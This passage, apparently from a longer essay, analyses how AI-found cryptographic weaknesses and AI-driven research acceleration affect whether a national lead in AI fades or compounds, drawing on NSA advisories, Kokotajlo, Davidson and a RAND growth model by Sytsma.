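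The public first heard of the weaknesses on 2 December, when the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the government's most sensitive networks, issued a joint statement with two other federal bodies. They said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). But the NSA also told the operators of those networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, a newer set of standards designed to resist quantum computers. The agencies disclosed that the weaknesses existed but not how to exploit them.

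Green and Long's conditions would favour saying nothing, because a new way of breaking codes is hard to replace and the countermeasure is already available. But the government was trying to protect Americans, not to frighten anyone, and a state that shares a weakness with its rival can't easily protect itself without also protecting the rival. Americans use the same cryptography as everyone else, and officials had to tell them to replace it. The warning reached America's adversaries too, and so will many of the repairs. Google and the software community Mozilla, for example, responded by speeding up their own moves to stronger encryption.

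The encryption weakness may keep some of its value after it is repaired. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the NSA's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt once they can. New encryption will protect new messages but not those already copied, and an agency that stored the old ones could keep reading them for as long as they contained anything useful.

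Quiet decryption is also much stealthier than sabotage, because the owner of the message may never find out. If stealth in the earlier example were 0.9 instead of 0.1, with a persistence of 0.95, the best threshold would fall from 0.61 to about 0.17 and the value would rise from 0.76 to about 3.5. The agency should then read nearly everything it can. A broken cipher is most valuable in constant use, as long as the agency doesn't act too visibly on what it reads.

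### The NSA's request and Goldwasser's reply

The government has also tried to limit who makes such discoveries. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report, cites two people familiar with the matter who said Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. Anthropic's pause began in October, according to one of them, and Google's work almost stopped in November. The NSA is considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work and let it see any important code-breaking result first. It isn't clear whether these would be formal requirements.

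OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to make such decisions about code-breaking. The security expert Christopher Soghoian said "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math" and expects the effort to fail because foreign companies will do the same research.

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, makes a more careful distinction in the essay *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026), published on 4 December. Goldwasser supports caution about disclosing discoveries that could threaten systems in use, since people need time to assess and repair those systems, but opposes slowing discovery itself. People trust a cipher because many experts have tried and failed to break it, and nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.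 Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though the argument doesn't depend on that.

A pause makes most sense if rivals would get the results mainly by stealing them, because a spy can't steal a discovery that hasn't been made. Intelligence officials did fear that China would steal the work. But a pause doesn't stop a rival from making the discovery independently. Three American companies had made faster progress than expected on the relevant mathematics, which suggests that the discovery doesn't require one exceptional team. One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If those estimates are right, the pause has used up about two-thirds of the time in which American researchers could expect to find the next weakness first.

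Goldwasser's position therefore seems stronger as long as people can act on the warnings. The NSA has a better case for delay where replacement is slow, since disclosing a weakness that defenders can't repair for five years mostly helps attackers. But that is an argument for keeping the details secret, which Goldwasser also accepts.

### Restricted models and faster repair

AI companies have also restricted access to some of the models that find weaknesses. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* says that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software vulnerabilities by itself at launch. Anthropic has kept the Mythos line for selected users. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) says that the two new models are the same underlying system. Fable is generally available with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organisations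 working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI said in September that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that only trusted testers would initially get its strongest abilities in that area.

Restricting these models differs from keeping a capability secret, because everyone knows the models exist. The companies want defenders to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have equally capable models. That works only until somebody else offers a comparable model without the restrictions. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that in August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. The companies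 also said in the letter that AI was already giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

If defenders make good use of that time, attackers' stored weapons will stop working sooner. Axelrod and Iliev predicted in 2014 that more searching for flaws would have this effect, and that owners would respond by using their weapons earlier and over smaller stakes. Flaws lasted well at the time because other people rarely found the same ones. Over three years, independent researchers rediscovered only about 3 to 5 percent of the hundreds of flaws that others had found in two popular web browsers. AI could raise that figure a great deal, because thousands of copies of similar models searching the same code are more likely to find the same flaws.

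Suppose a large program has 1,000 flaws that its defenders haven't found, and an attacker knows one of them. If the defenders find and repair 50 a year at random, the attacker's flaw has a persistence of 0.95. If AI lets them repair 500 a year, that persistence falls to 0.5. These are the two cases in the earlier table, so the attacker should be willing to use the flaw when the stakes are about a third as high. Better defence could therefore cause more attacks for a while, as attackers use weapons they would otherwise have saved.

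A known flaw can stay unrepaired, however. Axelrod and Iliev cite a study in which about 30 percent of publicly disclosed vulnerabilities still had no patch after a month. A hospital may be unable to switch off a machine to update it, and a patch can reveal the flaw to attackers before everybody has installed it. Mathematical weaknesses take even longer to fix, because engineers have to replace the algorithm everywhere it is used. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, argues that the measure of readiness is now how quickly an organisation can change its cryptography, not how much it trusts any particular algorithm. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward migrations they had planned for several years from now, but other organisations may find it harder to move so fast.

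### Could AI keep replacing what its owner uses up?

An attacker with capable AI might not care much about losing the use of one weakness if it could soon find another. The weakness is single-use, but the attacker would still have the AI system that found it.

Another small addition to the model lets owners replace a lost weakness. Suppose an owner who loses a weakness goes one period without one, then has a 90 percent chance each period of finding a replacement. Using a weapon then puts less at risk, so in the example with a persistence of 0.95, the best threshold falls from 0.61 to about 0.24. Losing the weapon leaves the owner worse off by about 0.30, compared with 0.76 when it was irreplaceable.

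A renewable supply would also make threats much easier. The owner could demonstrate one weakness, let the rival repair it, and claim to have more. In Green and Long's terms, the revealed weakness would no longer be unique. The rival might doubt the claim at first, but a second and third demonstration would make it harder to dismiss. This is probably the best answer to the conceal-or-reveal problem for a leader in AI, because the rival can repair each weakness without affecting the system that found it.

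Software looks like a good source of such weaknesses, and Axelrod and Iliev called the pool "ever renewable" because new versions of programs keep introducing flaws. But defenders can use AI too. Suppose, in the earlier example, that new code adds 50 flaws a year and defenders repair 5 percent of all existing flaws annually, which keeps the total at 1,000. If they repaired half of them every year instead, the total would eventually fall to about 100. An attacker whose AI was ten times better at searching would then find no more flaws than before, and each would be repaired much sooner. The attacker would do better if AI also led companies to write far more code without checking it properly, which is easy to imagine given how much code the AI laboratories now produce.

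The supply of mathematical weaknesses may be less renewable, because there are only a few widely used cryptographic standards and engineers don't accidentally add new weaknesses to them each month. In July, the cryptographer Matthew Green argued that AI was becoming good at breaking codes at an excellent time, because the world was already choosing replacements for its old algorithms (quoted in Willison, 2026). In the best case, the replacements will survive the new scrutiny and people will have more reason to trust them. But Green allowed that AI might undermine all the hard problems that such cryptography depends on.

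The evidence so far mostly supports the optimistic case. The December findings don't affect the main post-quantum standards. In November Anthropic published a new quantum attack on some of the mathematics behind post-quantum cryptography, but Goldwasser says it would take astronomical resources to threaten today's systems. Still, researchers have had these AI tools for only a short time, and the models of 2028 may break a standard that withstood those of 2026.

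An AI that could always find new weaknesses might still be unable to strike decisively again and again. Mitre's splendid first cyber strike would need many weaknesses to work at the same moment, against a rival that wasn't expecting it. If the strike failed, or if the owner demonstrated the capability beforehand, the rival could disconnect important networks, go back to radios and paper orders, and put its forces on alert, all without knowing which flaw the owner would use next. The owner's AI might find another weakness by the following morning, but the rival's command network might no longer be connected to anything the AI could attack.

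## Whether a lead fades or compounds

A rival that has put its forces on alert and gone back to paper orders can't keep that up forever, so an owner whose lead is growing can wait for the rival to relax. If the lead is shrinking, waiting mostly helps the rival, so the owner has a reason to act early, even on a plan it doesn't fully trust.

If a lead keeps compounding, the leader may not need to take a decisive act, because its rivals matter less every year even if nobody attacks them. The rivals are then under pressure to act early, which is roughly what supporters of MAIM expect.

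### A lead in months and a lead in ideas

In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo, now at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argued that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage even if AI progressed gradually. He started from a picture that doubters often held, in which AI is another industrial revolution, ten to a hundred times faster, with many countries advancing together and copying one another. Since the industrial revolution, he argued, a great power with technology 30 years ahead of everyone else's could probably have defeated them all. At the faster pace, a lead of between four months and three years should be enough, and technology companies often have leads that long.

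Kokotajlo also thought leaks and spying would not speed up to match, because they depend on people. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb.

A few months later, Kokotajlo found a mistake in the argument. Suppose AI developers together find 100 useful ideas a year, and the leader is three years ahead because it has kept 300 ideas to itself. If everyone's progress then speeds up tenfold, the others can find 300 ideas in under four months. For its lead to be worth 30 years of progress at the old rate, the leader would need 3,000 secret ideas, so it would have to collect another 2,700 during the speed-up. That is hard if most of its new ideas come from research that anyone can read.

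The argument is stronger if the leading projects keep nearly everything secret. They would then go through the same acceleration a few months apart, so the lead would stay the same in months but grow in capability. A six-month lead makes the leader's AI 1.4 times as good as its rival's if AI quality doubles every year, and about three times as good if it rises tenfold. If China is six months behind, that could therefore be a small gap in capability today and a large one in 2028.

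### Could one country outgrow the rest?

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Forethought researcher Tom Davidson applies similar reasoning to whole economies. Countries that grow at the same steady rate keep the same relative size. But after AGI, a country could spend its output on more AI and robots, which would produce more output, and bigger economies might then grow faster than smaller ones. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to accelerate growth much.

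In the simplest version, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. If it starts with output Y₀, and k is a constant, its output at time t is:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

If two blocs start with outputs of 60 and 40 and neither trade with nor copy each other, the smaller will have reached only 100 by the time the larger has grown tenfold, to 600. When the larger reaches 6,000, the smaller will have reached about 118. The smaller bloc's output will have nearly tripled, but its share of the total will have fallen from 40 percent to less than 2 percent. The formula eventually gives infinite output, so it can only describe growth before some physical limit slows it down.

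Trade makes this harder for a single country. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, and the countries that produce the rest could trade with one another and outgrow it. Davidson therefore thinks a country or bloc needs to start with more than half of world output, which the United States and its allies together already have. Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Davidson estimates that a similar rise would take the United States alone to about 70 percent.

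Davidson finds copying the most convincing objection. A follower can buy the leader's product and take it apart instead of having to make the discoveries itself. OpenAI made systems like o1 easier to build just by showing, when it announced the model, how performance rose with computing power. American AI companies would also want to sell abroad, because most of the world's workers and factories are there. For example, an American AI might teach German workers to build advanced robots, which would then be located in Germany.

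Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. The country would have to block profitable sales and accept slower growth for a while. Davidson thinks the most likely version is an American-led coalition trying to outgrow authoritarian countries, and also worries about a small group that has seized control of a government.

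Kokotajlo disputed the point about copying in the online discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*. He argued that if the leader's economy runs at a hundred times normal speed and engineers elsewhere need a year to copy a product, the copy will be obsolete when they finish. Davidson answered that those engineers would have AI help too, perhaps bought from the leader's companies.

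How much this helps depends on how far behind their AI is. Davidson accepted that in a very fast intelligence explosion, a six-month lead might be like having a thousand times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast. But he expects software improvements to reach a limit eventually. Followers would then get AI about as good as the leader's, possibly with years of factory-building still to go. Kokotajlo thinks a leader with a six-month head start might control more than half of the world's useful industry before followers caught up in AI.

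Kokotajlo also expects the leader to use its six months to slow its rivals down, with new weapons or political manoeuvres. Davidson, discussing whether a single company could outgrow the world, said such sabotage was probably Kokotajlo's strongest argument. So even a leader whose advantage compounds might need a decisive act at the start, to stop rivals from catching up before the economic gap gets large enough.

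A leader might also make a temporary lead permanent by claiming resources nobody owns. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth, so a country that took most of the rest would be very hard to catch. Davidson is unsure whether a country with 60 percent of world output could take much more than 60 percent of the resources in space, especially if others saw what it was doing.

### Sytsma's model

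Tobias Sytsma's RAND model, published in February 2026, combines copying, learning and investment in one set of equations. It tracks three gaps between a leading bloc and a following bloc. The technology gap, *x*, is how much better the leader's AI is. The deployment gap, *z*, is how much more work the leader gets AI to do across its economy. The hardware gap, *h*, covers the chips, data centres and energy needed to run AI.

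All the gaps are natural logarithms, so zero means the blocs are equal, 0.69 means the leader is twice as far along, and 4.6 means it is a hundred times as far along.

The leader begins with a first-mover advantage, a head start in all three that lasts a few months or years and then fades. After that, while there is plenty of hardware, the gaps change each year as follows:

- change in *x* = λₓ*x* + β*z*
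- change in *z* = ρ*x* + λ𝓏*z*
- change in *h* = μ*y* + λₕ*h*

Here *y* is the gap in income. Each λ is the rate at which a gap grows or shrinks by itself. When λ is negative, the gap fades as the follower copies and catches up, and a value of −0.14 halves it in about five years. β is how much the leader's AI improves because people use it more, and ρ is how much use grows when the AI improves. μ is how much hardware grows when income rises.

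Sytsma says a leader has a decisive economic advantage when these feedbacks keep widening the gap and nothing the follower can realistically do will restore the balance in time. If both λₓ and λ𝓏 are negative and hardware isn't scarce, this happens when:

βρ > λₓλ𝓏

A lead compounds only if the rate at which deployment produces learning, multiplied by the rate at which better technology produces deployment, exceeds the product of the two fading rates. Sytsma calls this a development flywheel.

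In one of Sytsma's illustrative cases, β and ρ are both 0.9 and both gaps fade at a rate of 0.2. The blocs diverge because 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 is greater than 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. A technology gap of 1 would support a deployment gap of 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5. Learning from that much extra use would add 0.9 × 4.5 = 4.05 a year to the technology gap, while copying would remove only 0.2.

In another case, a "scaling wall" makes further progress difficult, so β is 0.05, ρ is 0.1 and both gaps fade at 0.25. The blocs converge because 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 is less than 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625. A technology gap of 1 would support a deployment gap of only 0.4, and learning would add 0.02 a year to the technology gap while copying removed 0.25.

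When hardware is scarce, a leader can't learn from AI that it lacks the chips to run. The feedback loop then has to run through income, as the leader earns more, buys more hardware, runs more AI and learns from it. In that case, the blocs diverge if βμ is greater than λₓ(λₕ + μ).

| Case | β × ρ | λₓ × λ𝓏 | Plenty of hardware | Scarce hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development flywheel | 0.81 | 0.04 | Diverges | Diverges more slowly |
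| Scaling wall | 0.005 | 0.0625 | Converges | Converges |
| Stable gap | 0.08 | 0.0225 | Diverges | Converges very slowly |

With Sytsma's numbers and fast investment, the flywheel eventually doubles the logarithmic gap every year if hardware is plentiful, but only about every four and a half years if it is scarce. Each doubling squares the lead, so a twofold lead becomes fourfold and then sixteenfold. In the "stable gap" case, scarce hardware stops the gap from widening, but the gap then takes about 30 years to halve, so a government planning for the next decade would hardly notice the difference from a permanent lead.

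The model represents an intelligence explosion as a positive λₓ. The leader's AI helps it build better AI, so the technology gap widens even if nobody uses the AI for anything else.

### What the simulations produced

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with head starts of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, half with fast investment and half with slow. About 20 percent of runs converged in every group, with a high of just under 24 percent. Between 39 and 62 percent, depending on the group, reached a hundredfold income gap within 20 years, which requires the leader to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower. The remaining runs diverged so slowly that the leader was on average about 30 percent richer after 20 years.

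The length of the head start had little effect on whether the blocs diverged. With fast investment, lengthening it from 3 months to 24 raised the share of cases with a hundredfold gap from 46 to 62 percent, but the share that converged stayed at about a fifth. If the model is right, governments should worry less about how many months ahead a bloc is and more about whether its lead compounds.

An intelligence explosion occurred in 96 percent of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap, and these took about ten years on average. Nearly all the others came from leaders reinvesting their income in hardware. Only 2 of the 2,024 runs came from the pure flywheel, mostly because hardware shortages soon limit the growth of deployment.

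Sytsma also tested whether the follower could stop the leader once the leader was five times richer. The toughest policy, a strong form of "full-stack denial", limits the leader's access to advanced chips and its ability to expand. It prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 percent of runs without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12 percent of runs with one. In the remaining runs with an explosion, it delayed the gap by a little over a year on average. Acting earlier helped, but strong denial still prevented the gap in only about a quarter of the runs with an explosion.

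Restricting a rival's supplies is an odd policy for the country that is behind. The United States restricts China's access to chips partly because it and its allies control much of the supply chain. A country that is behind would need to control something the leader depends on, as China does with rare earths, and the leader would have years to find other suppliers.

### Why these shares are not probabilities

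Nobody knows the true values of the model's parameters, so Sytsma chose wide ranges and sampled them evenly. Because the share of simulations with a given outcome reflects those ranges as much as it reflects the world, the results don't show that a lead in AGI has a 50 percent chance of becoming a hundredfold lead.

Sytsma draws λₓ from a range of −0.30 to 0.50, which builds an intelligence explosion into 62.5 percent of draws before the simulation starts. If the range had stopped at 0.10, that share would have been 25 percent. β and ρ each range from 0 to 1, with no historical evidence behind either. Their product exceeds 0.108, the largest value that the fading rates can produce without an intelligence explosion, in about 65 percent of draws. So the flywheel condition usually holds too, unless hardware prevents it.

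The upper limit of 0.50 comes from a rough calculation. Sytsma starts with an estimate that AI software recently improved at a rate of about 1.4 a year (in logarithms). He supposes that automated research makes this four times faster, adding three times the original rate, that half of the extra progress improves the technology's quality, and that a quarter of that improvement stays with the leader after others have copied what they can. This gives 0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4, or about 0.53. But the result is the speed at which a leader pulls ahead, while λₓ describes a leader whose speed advantage grows with its lead. The two are equal only when the leader is about 2.7 times as good as the follower.

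The model also assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly and that its owners can deploy it reliably. The firms that economists surveyed in 2026 were far from that. Sytsma shows that a decisive economic advantage is still possible if people remain necessary, but extra AI would then raise output by less, so the timing would change.

The most doubtful assumption may be that each run keeps the same λₓ for 20 years. Davidson expects a software intelligence explosion to fizzle out, and Sytsma's explosive runs need about a decade to produce a hundredfold gap. If a leader whose AI is twice as good as its rival's has two years of explosion at the maximum rate of 0.50, its AI becomes about 6.6 times as good as the rival's, ignoring deployment and hardware. If the gap then fades at a rate of 0.15, it shrinks to about 2.6 times within five years. That leader would have a large advantage and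 know it was temporary, which is when a decisive act looks most tempting.

### The evidence from 2026

Leads in released models have been short, with estimates of the Chinese lag ranging from 90 days to a year. The best open-weight models are also Chinese, and a follower can copy them without spying because anyone can download and run them. According to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the top open-weight model on one independent index was Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot had released a month earlier.

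This looks like a lead that fades, or at least one that doesn't grow. But the estimates come from different people using different methods, and comparisons of released models leave out whatever the leading laboratories haven't released. A shorter lead in months can also contain more progress. If the leader is moving twice as fast as before, a three-month lead contains as much progress as a six-month lead used to.

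The leader may indeed be accelerating. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes an 11-week study of Anthropic by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, between August and October. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. Growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other laboratories' models.

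Anthropic's own estimate of how much of its research Claude leads rose steeply between February and August, which supports the same conclusion. But neither estimate shows that Anthropic's lead compounds. If every serious competitor uses AI in its research, they may all speed up together and stay about as many months apart.

Putting the new evidence into Sytsma's calculation gives a rough estimate of how fast a lead would grow. The AI Futures Project takes METR's figures to mean that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times faster. If only the leader had this speed-up, and the other assumptions held, λₓ would be 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 1.4, or about 0.12. A twofold lead in technology would then become fourfold in a little under six years, which is an intelligence explosion in the model's sense, though a slow one. If the follower had most of the same speed-up, λₓ would be much closer to zero, and ordinary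 copying might be enough to close the gap.

Secrecy might help a lead compound. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. Kokotajlo described this hoarding of ideas in 2019. But companies still publish a good deal, and they sell access to models whose answers competitors can study.

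Computing power is growing so fast that a leader's existing stock of chips doesn't protect its lead for long. Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. Suppose a leader has 80 percent of all AI computing power and a follower has 20 percent, but from now on they buy equal amounts. If the total also grows 2.5-fold a year, the leader's advantage falls from fourfold to about 1.2-fold in two years. If the leader instead keeps buying 80 percent of the new chips, its advantage stays at fourfold. A government that wants to preserve a hardware lead therefore has to keep control of new supply.

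In the best-known recent forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all the participating forecasters at the AI Futures Project expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. This means, roughly, that a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the best human ones without AI. The forecasters give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

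These forecasts have changed a lot. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model gave less than a 4 percent chance that progress would be 1.7 times faster by November. The group had also overestimated the pace of progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65 percent of the pace in their scenario *AI 2027*, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent. These errors don't make the new forecast wrong, but a government would be unwise to bet its security on the exact year.

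Even a rapid intelligence explosion might not give its owner a lasting lead. Lifland and colleagues think that if a superhuman AI researcher were developed in the near future, China could probably steal the method for training it, and perhaps the model itself. If China also had enough chips to make good use of what it stole, it might start its own explosion a few months later. Whether those months mattered would depend on how much the leader could do in that time.

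### Would a hundredfold economy bring obedience?

Sytsma says that calling an economic advantage decisive is "not a claim about coercive dominance", and experience supports this distinction. In an exchange that Davidson posted in the discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, Winter-Levy cites North Korea, whose nuclear weapons let it defy a country with 1,000 times its economic output, ten times Sytsma's threshold for a decisive advantage.

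Davidson replied that such a large economic advantage would also bring a technological one, which would probably let the leader remove the rival's ability to retaliate at some point. If the leader were a hundred times richer and spent 10 percent of its output on AI hardware, it would be spending ten times the rival's entire output every year. Similar sums might buy missile defences and ocean sensors that nobody can afford today. But the economic advantage would then matter because it funded a disarming capability, which the leader would still have to build and trust.

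The follower would probably see this coming. In Sytsma's explosive runs, the gap takes about ten years on average to reach a hundredfold, and for much of that time the follower could still retaliate. It could add to its arsenal, demand a share of the new technology, or threaten war if the leader began to build a defence that might work. The leader might find it cheaper to pay for the follower's cooperation than to overcome its resistance, since at a hundredfold gap a gift worth a tenth of the follower's output would cost the leader only a thousandth of its own.

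A follower could also be much richer than it is today despite a hundredfold gap. If the two economies started out equal and the leader's grew a thousandfold while the follower's grew tenfold, the follower could afford about ten times as many missile submarines as it has now. Until the leader could find nearly all of them, the follower would have little more reason to obey than North Korea has today.
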